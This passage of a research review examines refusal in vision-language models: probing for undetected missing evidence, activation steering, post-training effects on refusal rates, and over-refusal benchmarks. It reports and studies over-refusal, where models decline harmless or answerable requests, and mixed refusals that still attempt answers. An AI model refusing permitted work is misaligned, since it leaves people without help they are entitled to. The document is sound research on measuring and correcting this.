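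Models typically declined ill-posed questions about four times as often as questions with missing visual evidence. With ordinary prompts, Qwen3-VL-8B declined 63% of the ill-posed questions in the chaotic set but 0.2% of the questions about videos that stopped too early. A model can detect a false premise from the wording alone, so refusals of ill-posed questions are a poor measure of whether it has looked for the evidence.

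Probes trained and tested on the same set separated the two versions perfectly, even in the model's first layer. Pramono and colleagues did not count this as evidence of detection, because a wall or a missing ending makes the videos look different, so they trained each probe on one set and tested it on another. For Qwen3-VL-8B, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 across the 12 combinations. It was 0.76 when the probe was trained on occlusion and tested on chaotic motion, and 0.88 in the other direction. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each comes from whichever of 37 layers did best on the test set.

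The model may have declined the questions that were easy for the probes to classify. To rule this out, Pramono and colleagues repeated the test using only unanswerable questions that the model had answered, paired with their answerable versions. The average AUROC fell by at most 0.03. They also found transferable signals in Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, although some combinations were close to chance in this stricter test.

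They conclude that the main obstacle is expression, not perception. That fits the unanswerable questions better than the answerable ones, where better perception would clearly help. When a die's final position was visible, models named the colour of its top face correctly only 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing among six colours.

Sometimes the detection appears only in the model's written reasoning. Pramono and colleagues read the reasoning behind about 100 unsupported answers per model and found that, for models with reasoning enabled, 17% to 24% of cases contained doubts that the final answer left out. The largest Qwen3-VL Thinking model expressed doubt most often, yet it declined only 29% of unanswerable questions, compared with 38% for the Instruct version of the same size.

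### Steering refusal through internal features

Pramono and colleagues next used activation steering to alter the signal directly. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable videos from the average for unanswerable ones, then added the difference to Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states while it handled questions from another set. When the instruction permitted "I don't know", the model refused 54% of answerable questions, up from 11%. Subtracting the difference instead reduced its refusals of unanswerable questions from 67% to 32%.

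Without that instruction, adding the difference raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of answerable questions only from 0% to 1%. It raised them from 3% to 17% in Gemma and from 13% to 50% in LLaVA. Of the three models, then, only Qwen3-VL-8B showed strong resistance to refusing under an ordinary prompt.

These experiments show that the direction can influence refusal, but they did so by making the models decline questions they could have answered. The direction might therefore represent a general tendency to hedge. Pramono and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not traced how the models' ordinary refusals arise, so those refusals may not depend on the direction.

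Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) take a more selective approach in *Dr. No*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B on multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option and kept the questions it handled correctly. They then found the features most active when it abstained and those most active when it answered. While the model processes a new prompt, Dr. No strengthens three abstention features and weakens three answering features. It makes larger changes when the abstention features are already active, to avoid causing refusals of answerable questions.

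On UNK-VQA, Dr. No balanced answering answerable questions and declining unanswerable ones better than methods that reject low-confidence answers. It also worked well on the two parts of Miyai and colleagues' benchmark where the image or the answer options don't match the question. It helped less when the options left out the correct answer, and rejecting low-confidence answers remained competitive there. Hasanov and colleagues measure the balance with a harmonic mean, which can improve because the threshold is better placed or because the method is better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

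Different kinds of missing evidence may need different signals. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the directions for hidden and prematurely ended events were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.05 (1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles). Steering with the occlusion direction also produced refusals on the chaotic questions, but steering with the chaotic direction had little effect on the occlusion questions.

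### Refusals for missing knowledge and for safety

Evidence-based and safety refusal might also share signals for refusing. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They tested three text-only language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a version of each with additional refusal training.

Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests. In each set, one request calls for a refusal because the model cannot know the answer, such as a fictional person's phone number. Another calls for a refusal because complying would be unsafe, such as a request for a real private individual's phone number. The other two are answerable versions of these requests. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in hidden states between the requests to refuse and their answerable versions.

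The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a shared direction, out of a maximum of 1. These values are high partly because they define the shared direction as the one halfway between the other two, so even two directions at right angles would score 0.71.

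A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge-based requests correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge-based refusals was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety requests, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues propose that a shared process first commits the model to refusing, and that later layers supply the reason.

Their selection of requests limits what this shows about detection. They kept a set only if all six models refused the two requests that called for refusal and answered the other two. A reason to refuse and a coming refusal therefore always occurred together, so the shared direction could represent the refusal rather than recognition of the reason.

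If the result held for image input, safety training could also make a model decline more questions about missing evidence, and perhaps more answerable ones. Training on missing evidence might affect safety refusal less. If both kinds of refusal begin with the same commitment to refuse, and the model chooses the reason later, that could explain why it would cite privacy when the photograph does not show the customer's illness.

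### Capability, detection and expression

These studies suggest that capability and refusal are weakly related because greater capability may improve a model's ability to detect missing evidence, while post-training determines whether the model reports it. One could test the effect of capability on detection by measuring both detection and reporting at several model sizes within a family. *From Knowing to Abstaining* measures both at two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model family from 2025.

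| Measure | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe F1, direct answering | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| AUROC of judgement direction, direct answering | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| AUROC of judgement direction, explicit judgement | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| d′ of explicit judgements | 1.36 | 2.02 |
| Unanswerable questions declined, direct answering | 13.3% | 18.5% |

The internal signal is only slightly stronger in the larger model, and by the first measure the difference could easily be chance. The increase in unprompted refusals is also within the margin of error of about 8 points. Explicit judgement clearly improves, with d′ rising by 0.66 against a margin of error of about 0.47.

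The AUROC figures for explicit judgement correspond to a d′ of about 2.0 for the 3B model and 2.3 for the 7B. The 3B model's yes-or-no replies have a d′ of 1.36, so they seem to lose much of the information in its hidden states, while the 7B model's replies seem to lose little. Greater size may therefore have helped the 7B model report a signal that the 3B model already had. This reading is tentative because there are only two model sizes, and the AUROC and the replies were measured on different questions.

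Other comparisons of model size measure only behaviour. In LLaVA-1.5, going from 7B to 13B improved explicit judgements by less than the margin of error, and direct refusals stayed at or near zero. Pramono and colleagues tested the Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters, but probed only the smaller one. When told to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the 8B model declined 7.8% of the questions about chaotic videos that ended early, and the 235B model declined 57.9%. Each wrongly declined 0.6% of the answerable versions, so the larger model was much better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones. The larger model may have received more frames from each video, which could explain some of its advantage.

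There is good evidence that post-training can change whether a model says evidence is missing without much change in its general capability. Rep2Act did so with fewer than 5,000 training examples, and the post-training by Suresh and colleagues had a similar effect. After Rep2Act training, the 3B model had a d′ of about 2.2 on VAD-R, close to the d′ its hidden states supported before training. This fits the idea that the training mostly taught the model to act on a signal it already had.

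It is less certain that developers' own post-training keeps models from expressing the signal. *From Knowing to Abstaining* proposes this on the grounds that such training mostly rewards giving an answer, but it does not compare a model before and after post-training. The habit of answering could also come from pretraining, since ordinary image-question data rarely include refusals. Probing the same model at each stage of its training and recording how often it declined would help separate these explanations.

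## How instructions and post-training change refusal

If a model can detect missing evidence but rarely refuses, its developer may be able to change how often it does so without making it larger or more capable. In October 2026, Suresh and colleagues compared written instructions, post-training and direct changes to a model's activations as ways of doing this. They tested three open models from 2025 (InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B) on the same 900 unanswerable questions from MoHoBench. The questions concern 176 images that the researchers had not used in training.

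### Instructions before and after the question

Each model received the questions alone and with each of three instructions:

- **Evidence.** Refuse, and explain why, if the image lacks enough evidence or the answer is uncertain.
- **Safety.** Refuse to help with anything harmful or illegal, but answer harmless requests normally.
- **General.** "If the following request should not be answered, refuse and briefly explain why."

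The questions are all harmless, so the safety instruction gives a model no reason to refuse them. The table shows refusal rates with each instruction placed before or after the question.

| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Evidence, before | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Evidence, after | 33.3% | 57.3% | 79.9% |
| Safety, before | 27.1% | 32.9% | 33.1% |
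| Safety, after | 24.2% | 26.8% | 32.3% |
| General, before | 55.3% | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| General, after | 47.0% | 45.0% | 62.0% |

The apparent effect of model size depends on the instruction. With no instruction, InternVL3-8B refuses 12.7 points more often than InternVL3-2B. Putting the evidence instruction before the question widens the gap to 24.5 points, while putting the general instruction there narrows it to 2.1 points.

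The smaller model also seems to respond partly to the mere mention of refusing. The safety instruction raised InternVL3-2B's refusal rate by 13.2 points when placed before the question, compared with 6.3 points for InternVL3-8B. It had no clear effect on Qwen. The models gave safety as their reason in at most 2.4% of responses.

Many of the extra refusals concern matters of opinion, where it is debatable whether a model should refuse. With the evidence instruction before the question, InternVL3-8B refused 51.8% of subjective or philosophical questions, up from 2.6%. These questions make up about a third of the test but 43% of the model's extra refusals.

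Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusal by about 8 points in both InternVL models but raised it by 15 points in Qwen. Moving the general instruction produced the same contrast. Suresh and colleagues do not identify a cause, but two opposing influences could explain it. An instruction at the end is the last text before the response, which may give it more weight. However, the instructions refer to "the following" question or request, which is wrong when they come after the question. Qwen may be more sensitive to the instruction's position and InternVL to the incorrect wording, depending on how their developers arranged prompts in training. Repeating the test with "the question above" would help separate the two influences.

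Many individual responses changed in ways the totals don't show. Moving the evidence instruction to the end made InternVL3-2B answer 113 questions it had declined and decline 45 it had answered. Models switched between answering and refusing in 14% to 24% of cases when an instruction's position changed. Many of these switches may have little to do with position, since many questions seem to lie close to the models' refusal thresholds. When Suresh and colleagues added a random vector to the hidden states, with the evidence instruction before the question, 9% to 14% of responses also switched.

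### How the training methods work

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate example responses. For the question about the pharmacy customer's illness, the example might be "The photograph does not show what the customer is being treated for." Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The model receives the image, the question and the example response up to some point.
2. It assigns a probability to every possible next token.
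3. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct one. A probability of 20% gives a loss of 1.61, and 90% gives 0.11.
4. An optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over the response, and repeats this for the other examples.

For an image V, a question Q and a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

SFT loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | V, Q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

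Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses. Here the preferred response y⁺ could be the refusal above, and the rejected response y⁻ could be "The customer has diabetes."

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model.
2. Both the model in training and the reference model assign a probability to each complete response.
3. The training program calculates how much more or less likely each response has become relative to the reference, and compares the two changes:

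   m = β · [log(p(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻))]

4. The loss is −log(1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)), which falls as m rises. An optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The constant β controls how strongly a given change in the probabilities affects the loss. At the start, the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if the refusal becomes ten times as likely and the diabetes answer a tenth as likely, m rises to about 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49.

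SimPO and ORPO are related methods that need no reference model. SimPO compares the preferred and rejected responses by their average log-probability per token and requires the preferred one to lead by a set margin. ORPO combines the SFT loss with a term that raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

None of these methods necessarily improves discrimination between answerable and unanswerable questions. If every training example about missing evidence ends in a refusal, a model can reduce its loss by refusing more questions of every kind. Only answerable questions paired with proper answers penalize this, most effectively when they closely resemble the unanswerable ones.

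### Refusal rates after training

Suresh and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 examples with each method. Each cell in the table shows the refusal rate without an instruction, then the rate with the evidence instruction before the question.

| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13.9% / 40.9% | 26.6% / 65.4% | 34.7% / 65.0% |
| SFT | 87.7% / 99.7% | 90.3% / 98.3% | 94.9% / 99.9% |
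| ORPO | 83.9% / 99.1% | 87.3% / 96.7% | 94.2% / 99.6% |
| DPO | 40.4% / 75.1% | 31.1% / 70.4% | 88.7% / 92.8% |
| SimPO | 20.0% / 48.2% | 27.7% / 68.2% | 38.9% / 69.8% |

SFT had a far larger effect than the difference in size between the two InternVL3 models. Because percentages compress differences near 100%, the rates are compared here in standard deviations, using the function z from signal-detection theory. Without instructions or added training, the 8B model's rate was 0.46 standard deviations above the 2B model's. The evidence instruction raised the rate by 0.9 for the 2B model and 1.0 for the 8B model, while SFT raised it by 2.2 and 1.9, respectively. After DPO, the 2B model refused more often than the 8B model.

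Without matched answerable questions, Suresh and colleagues could not tell whether these shifts came from better discrimination or a lower refusal threshold.

None of the trained models refused when asked to explain what was in each of the 176 images. This shows that they do not refuse everything, but it is a weak test of over-refusal. A model can describe an image using any visible content, but to answer a question about the colour of the pharmacist's coat, it must decide whether that detail is visible. It could therefore describe every photograph and still decline many such questions.

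Accuracy on 650 MMMU questions also changed little, by between −2.15 and +0.92 points, with no clear effect in any model. But general benchmarks can miss over-refusal too. Rep2Act, the training method from *From Knowing to Abstaining*, made a 3B model over-refuse more but barely changed its scores on such benchmarks.

### Responses that refuse and answer at once

Some of the trained models' refusals also contain an attempt to answer. With no instruction, or with the evidence instruction before the question, at most 5.3% of responses mixed the two before training. Under the same conditions, the share reached 30.8% after SFT and 33.2% after ORPO in InternVL3-2B, and 24.1% after DPO in Qwen.

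In *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO. When asked about the purpose of an item on a table, the trained model responded that it could not determine this, then added that the item could be a phone or a lamp. Training could produce such responses by teaching a model to open with a refusal without removing its earlier tendency to answer. Training examples that follow a refusal with background information could have the same effect, and *MoHoBench*'s instructions for writing refusals allowed such additions.

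Mixed responses make the highest refusal rates misleading. After SFT and with the evidence instruction, InternVL3-2B refused 897 of 900 questions, but 277 of its responses were mixed. The judge labeled only three responses "attempted answer", so at least 274 of the refusals also attempted an answer, and at most 69% of the responses were clean refusals. Suresh and colleagues define attempted answers to include responses that also contain refusal language, so the judge should arguably have counted many of the mixed responses as missed refusals.

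Training still had a large effect when Suresh and colleagues excluded every question with a mixed response before or after training. Without an instruction, SFT raised InternVL3-2B's refusal rate by 71.8 points on the remaining questions, compared with 73.8 points on all questions.

### The alignment experiments in MoHoBench

Zhu, Duan and colleagues had already tried the same methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two InternVL2.5 models. They paired refusals improved by GPT-4o and o1 with attempts to answer the same questions. To limit over-refusal, they mixed 5,000 of these pairs with 5,000 from RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections to model responses. On 1,320 unanswerable questions, SFT and ORPO raised the three models' refusal rates from 13–29% to 95–99%.

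The reasons for refusing mostly scored lower after training. GPT-4o rated them from 1 to 10, where 1 to 3 means no explanation and 7 to 10 means a sound explanation that fits the image.

| Refusal rationality | Before | SFT | ORPO | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.99 | 3.10 | 3.69 | 5.44 | 6.20 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 5.10 | 3.32 | 3.62 | – | 4.88 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 6.52 | 3.56 | 4.27 | 5.14 | 6.75 |

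Part of the fall could come from how the score is averaged. The average covers only refusals, so before training it mainly includes questions whose defects the model recognized unprompted. After training, it also includes harder questions.

The lowest scores are also hard to reconcile with the published examples. When asked about pepperoni and mushrooms on some pizzas, the fine-tuned Qwen model replied that the toppings were broccoli, cheese, sun-dried tomatoes and olives, so the question rested on a false premise. This is a full explanation, yet the model's average of 3.10 is close to the range for no explanation. GPT-4o also rated the Qwen model's responses 7.04 for helpfulness, which is surprisingly high for a model that refuses almost everything. The examples may be unusually good, or the two scores may have been swapped in some rows.

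In a second experiment, Zhu, Duan and colleagues trained the models only on photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and tested them on images from another source. After DPO, Qwen refused 99.91% of the unanswerable questions, but its MMMU score fell from 50.85% to 17.03%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model had probably started declining MMMU questions or giving responses that the scoring program could not use. The two InternVL models' MMMU scores fell by less than two points.

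### Why the two SimPO results differ

SimPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate to 99.62% in Zhu, Duan and colleagues' main test, but only to 38.9% in Suresh and colleagues' experiment. The first study used o3-mini as a judge and counted indirect refusals, while the second used Qwen3.5 to sort refusals by reason. But both studies found similar refusal rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training (28.9% and 34.7%) and after SFT (98.9% and 94.9%), so differences in the judges and test questions probably explain little of the 61-point gap after SimPO.

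The training data may also have been similar. Both teams used 10,000 examples, and Suresh and colleagues drew 5,000 of theirs from questions that almost all belong to MoHoBench's four categories. These similarities are consistent with Suresh and colleagues having reused Zhu, Duan and colleagues' training set, but do not prove it.

A more likely explanation is that SimPO trained the models less strongly than SFT did. In Suresh and colleagues' experiment, SimPO changed whether Qwen answered correctly on only 8 of the 650 MMMU questions, while SFT changed it on 70. For InternVL3-8B, the figures were 2 and 40. SimPO seems to have hardly changed how these models refused or answered.

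The hardware also suggests that the two groups trained their models differently. Zhu, Duan and colleagues used four processors with 80 GB of memory each, while Suresh and colleagues used one with 48 GB. Updating every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model by the usual method takes more than 100 GB, so Suresh and colleagues probably used a memory-saving method, such as training a small add-on. Add-ons often need a higher learning rate, which controls the size of each update, than full training does. Zhu, Duan and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for SimPO, a tenth of their rate for DPO. A similar rate could have been too low for an add-on, but Suresh and colleagues do not report their learning rates.

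Their ranking of the four methods is therefore weak evidence about which one works best. For instance, DPO barely changed refusal in InternVL3-8B but raised InternVL2.5-8B's refusal rate from 13.1% to 96.9% in the earlier study. The models differ, and the learning rates and the number of weights trained may differ too.

### Training and prompts tested on answerable questions

In *MMOOC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The table shows accuracy on shifted in-context questions, refusal rationality (here out of 100) on out-of-context questions, and scores on MMStar.

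| Model and training | Accuracy, answerable | Refusal rationality | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 76.0 | 14.5 | 64.19 |
| + SFT | 90.0 | 27.0 | 58.95 |
| + DPO | 79.5 | 20.5 | 61.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.0 | 43.0 | 65.13 |
| + SFT | 84.0 | 49.5 | 61.39 |
| + DPO | 80.5 | 44.5 | 63.48 |
| InternVL3-2B | 82.0 | 27.5 | 60.77 |
| + SFT | 80.0 | 41.0 | 56.43 |
| + DPO | 81.5 | 31.0 | 58.64 |

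SFT also raised the refusal rate on out-of-context questions in all three models. For Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, by 14 points. A lower refusal threshold alone should have reduced that accuracy, so this is the best evidence in these experiments that training can improve a model's ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Some of the gain could still come from better answers, since accuracy does not separate over-refusals from wrong answers. For the other two models, accuracy changed by only 2 points.

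Model size mattered more in this experiment than in Suresh and colleagues'. SFT raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rationality by 12.5 points, but the 2B model still scored 16 points below the 8B model, which had no added training. Learning to refuse more often may be easier for a small model than learning to identify what is missing from an image.

SFT lowered MMStar scores by 3.7 to 5.2 points, and DPO lowered them by 1.7 to 2.4. The trained models may have declined some MMStar questions, or they may have become worse at answering them. The two Qwen3-VL models' scores before training also differ by almost 6 points from the Qwen Team's published scores. Differences in testing method can therefore shift MMStar scores by as much as training appeared to lower them, although scores fell after training in all six comparisons.

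Suresh and colleagues found no such loss on MMMU, but they could have missed one in Qwen. Its MMMU score changed by an estimated −2.15 points after SFT, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.77 to +0.46.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also compared prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B. A prompt that told the model to refuse when appropriate improved its results on out-of-context questions but worsened them on answerable ones, as a lower refusal threshold would. Chain-of-thought prompting balanced the two better, possibly because writing out the reasoning helped the model separate a false premise from the part of the question it could answer. Chain-of-thought sometimes made refusal worse in other tests, such as those by Miyai and colleagues, so the benefit may not extend to other models or questions.

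Instructions can also undermine good refusal. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested models with misleading prompts, the strongest model, o1, became noticeably worse at refusing. Adding noise to the images had only a small effect on its answers.

### Changing activations directly

To steer activations, Suresh and colleagues averaged the model's hidden states over questions it had naturally refused and subtracted the average over questions it had answered, matching the two sets by question category. Adding this vector while the model processed new questions raised refusal by 1.1 to 15.1 points across the three models and seven instruction conditions. Without an instruction, the gains were 8.0 points for InternVL3-2B, 4.4 for InternVL3-8B and 5.2 for Qwen, much smaller than the effect of the evidence instruction.

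The direction of the vector mattered, since random vectors and vectors made from shuffled labels did not clearly increase refusal in either condition where Suresh and colleagues tried them. The steered models refused none of 704 requests for descriptions, but this result has the same weakness as the description test after training.

A simple calculation shows why this kind of steering may only lower the threshold. Suppose a model refuses whenever a weighted sum of its hidden state, w · h, exceeds a cut-off. Adding a fixed vector v with strength α gives

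w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

The last term is the same for every question, so answerable and unanswerable questions move equally far towards refusal and d′ does not change. Real models have further, nonlinear layers, so steering could affect some questions more than others. Testing the model on matched answerable questions would show whether it does.

Yang and colleagues introduced a configurable refusal method in February 2026 that avoids this limit by making the change depend on the question. They first append a fixed refusal, such as "Sorry," to questions on excluded topics and measure how this changes the model's hidden states. They then train a small network to reproduce that change for excluded questions and leave the hidden states unchanged for permitted ones. Part of the training encourages the network to use the image as well as the text.

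In a biology test, the method worked far better than a written rule. The rule made four older open models refuse at most 2.5% of excluded questions, according to human raters, whereas LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 95.0% with the trained network. The selectivity comes from the component that protects permitted questions. Without it, the model refused almost everything, and d′ fell from about 4.2 to −0.2.

Questions are much easier to separate by topic than by whether they can be answered, because the wording alone is often enough to tell whether a question is about biology. Using the method for evidence-based refusal would require the network to detect missing evidence, and the internal signals researchers have found for one kind of missing evidence do not always work for another.

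## Refusing harmful requests that involve images

Some requests call for refusal even though the image contains everything a model needs to answer. The words alone often do not show which requests these are, because an image can change what the words mean. The following examples are invented:

- **Harmless words with a harmful image.** A user photographs a page of instructions for making a poison and asks a model to type it out neatly.
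- **Harm that arises only from the combination.** A user photographs the back door of a closed pharmacy and asks, "What's the quietest way in?" The photograph is harmless, and so is the question if it is about a crowded museum.
- **An alarming image with a legitimate request.** A user photographs used syringes on a pavement and asks whom to call to have them removed.

A model that judged only the text would comply with the poison and pharmacy requests, while one that refused whenever an image looked alarming would decline to help with the syringes. *VLSBench* (2024) pairs harmless text with both safe and unsafe images, so that the text does not reveal the danger. It also describes SIUO, a set of 168 handmade examples in which the text and image are each safe but together can lead to an unsafe response.

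### Safe completion

Refusing and complying can both be wrong when a request has harmless and harmful parts. Suppose the pharmacy customer photographs her prescription and writes, "Read me the dose, then copy the doctor's signature so I can write my own refill." A full refusal would withhold a dose she needs to know, and full compliance would help her commit forgery. A better response gives the dose, declines to copy the signature and suggests asking the doctor for a refill. This is a safe completion, in which a model fulfils the harmless part of a request and warns about or withholds the harmful part.

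In October 2025, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, tested how often models do this when the request is harmless but the image contains harmful text. They built the benchmark in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 wrote harmful instructions, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, confirmed that they were harmful and sorted them into 12 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and defamation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the harmful words to give each instruction a harmless twin. A question about making a bomb might become one about making a cake.
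3. Llama Guard 4 and Claude 3 Haiku checked the twins, and Ren and colleagues discarded any that seemed doubtful.
4. A program turned every instruction into an image of black text.

The test set has 100 harmful instructions and their 100 twins in each category. Each appears in its original form and in five variations, such as rotated or translated text, making 14,400 images in total. The request is always "Describe the image." According to Ren and colleagues, the best response describes the lettering and layout and warns that the text is dangerous, without repeating it.

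Language models sorted the responses into direct answers and refusals. Ren and colleagues also report the safe-completion rate, the share of harmful-text images that a model both describes and warns about. Their refusal rate includes safe completions, so they subtract these to get the over-refusal rate. Their instruction robustness gap is the direct-answer rate on harmless text minus the direct-answer rate on harmful text. The table shows results for the original images.

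| Model | Refusal rate, harmful text | Safe completion | Over-refusal | Refusal rate, harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.1% | 8.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.5% | 12.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 0.2% | 70.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 58.8% | 0.3% | 58.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.9% | 3.2% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8% | 0.3% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
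| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.0% | 1.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 20.1% | 5.6% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.9% | 2.8% | 18.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 6.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4.8% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.8% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.2% | 0.2% | 41.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.3% | 0.7% | 69.6% | 12.7% |
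| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 35.7% | 0.2% | 35.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 7.0% | 0.4% | 6.6% | 1.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to describe most images of harmful text but almost none of the harmless ones, giving it a robustness gap of nearly 70 points. GPT-5, by contrast, answered directly 97.2% of the time. GPT-5 Nano had the highest safe-completion rate, at 12.9%. Llama 4 Scout's refusals of harmless text seem to come from confusion rather than caution, since it sometimes followed the text in the image instead of describing it.

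The safe-completion rates are probably too low. Under the published judging prompt, a response only has to contain a description to count as a safe completion, and nearly every direct answer would. Yet no model's safe-completion rate exceeds its refusal rate, so Ren and colleagues must have looked for safe completions only among the refusals. A response that described the whole image and then added a warning may not have been counted.

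A direct answer is also not necessarily a missed refusal. The images contain harmful requests, not instructions for carrying them out, so repeating the text reveals little dangerous information. A user who finds a note about self-harm may need to know exactly what it says. Ren and colleagues acknowledge such cases but still think the best default is to give a warning without repeating the text.

Refusals also depended on details that should not matter. A noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70% to 82%, and translating the text into Chinese lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's direct-answer rate from 80% to 61%.

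### Developer, model family and size

Ren and colleagues conclude that over-refusal is independent of model size and depends on how each developer trains for safety. Comparisons within model families support the first claim, since size has no consistent effect. Over-refusal falls from 18.1% to 4.6% between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but rises from 6.6% to 35.5% between the 11B and 90B versions of Llama 3.2. Llama 4 Scout over-refuses more than Llama 4 Maverick, which has more total parameters. Each rate is based on 1,200 images, so these differences are far too large to be due to chance.

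A model's generation predicts its refusal rate on harmful text much better than its developer does. Grouping the 18 models into seven families (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Qwen, Mistral, Llama 4 and Llama 3.2) accounts for about 87% of the variation in refusal rates, compared with an average of about 35% for random groups of the same sizes. Grouping the models by developer accounts for only 32%, compared with 24% for random groups. For example, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are both made by OpenAI but are near opposite ends of the table.

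A change in safety training is the most likely reason, since OpenAI has promoted safe completion as an alternative to refusal. But Ren and colleagues did not compare versions of one model with different safety training, so their results cannot establish the cause. The gap between the two Llama 3.2 models shows that models in the same family can behave very differently.

Text-only models seem more consistent. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured harmful compliance and over-refusal in 21 open models and found that each family's tendencies were stable across generations and sizes. Llama models were more cautious, while Qwen and DeepSeek were more permissive.

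### Harmless requests with alarming images

*MOSSBench* (2024) was an early test of whether models are oversensitive to harmless requests about images. Its 300 image-text pairs fall into three categories, which *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) lists as exaggerated risk, negated harm and counterintuitive interpretation. For instance, a photograph of a toy gun could fall under exaggerated risk, and a poster against drug abuse could fall under negated harm because it shows harm in order to oppose it.

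*MOSSBench* traces refusals to three stages: perceiving the image, working out the user's intent and judging safety. A model shown a toy gun could mistake it for a real one, recognize the toy but suspect the user of planning a robbery, or understand the image and the intent but still apply too strict a rule. Better perception would correct only the first of these errors.

Some newer models refuse very few of these requests. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, trained InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B to decline harmful and unanswerable requests. Even after this training, the models refused only 4% and 5% of the requests in MOSSBench, respectively. Such low rates alone do not show good judgement. Before the training, InternVL3-2B properly refused only 20% of the harmful requests in a separate test, so it mostly answered them.

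*ContraSafe-VL* (2026) reports that training on safety preferences can make Qwen2-VL, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL over-refuse more than they did before it, as measured on MOSSBench and a similar test. However, models trained on the ContraSafe-VL dataset were both safer and less prone to over-refusal than models trained on the older datasets in the comparison, so the choice of data did more than change how readily the models refused.

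### The same words in safe and unsafe scenes

*Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) introduced MSSBench, a benchmark of 1,960 request-image pairs that tests whether a model takes the scene into account. The request is safe in half of the scenes and dangerous in the other half. A question about practising a golf swing, for example, is harmless on a lawn but not in a crowded pharmacy. The model should help when the scene is safe and point out the risk when it isn't, but the models of 2024 failed to point it out in most of the unsafe scenes.

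The wording of MSSBench's chat questions does not reveal which scene is safe, so a model that ignores the image should average 50%. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3.5, a 2026 model family, on these questions, and they did little better than that. *SafeRI* also tested the models on XSTest, a text-only test with 250 safe requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones.

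| Model | MSSBench | XSTest (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 52.7% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.3% | 90.5% |

All three models could usually tell a harmful request from a harmless one when the difference was in the words. When the difference was in the image, they responded cautiously only 5 to 7 percentage points more often for unsafe scenes than for safe ones. Larger models did no better, at least up to 9B parameters.

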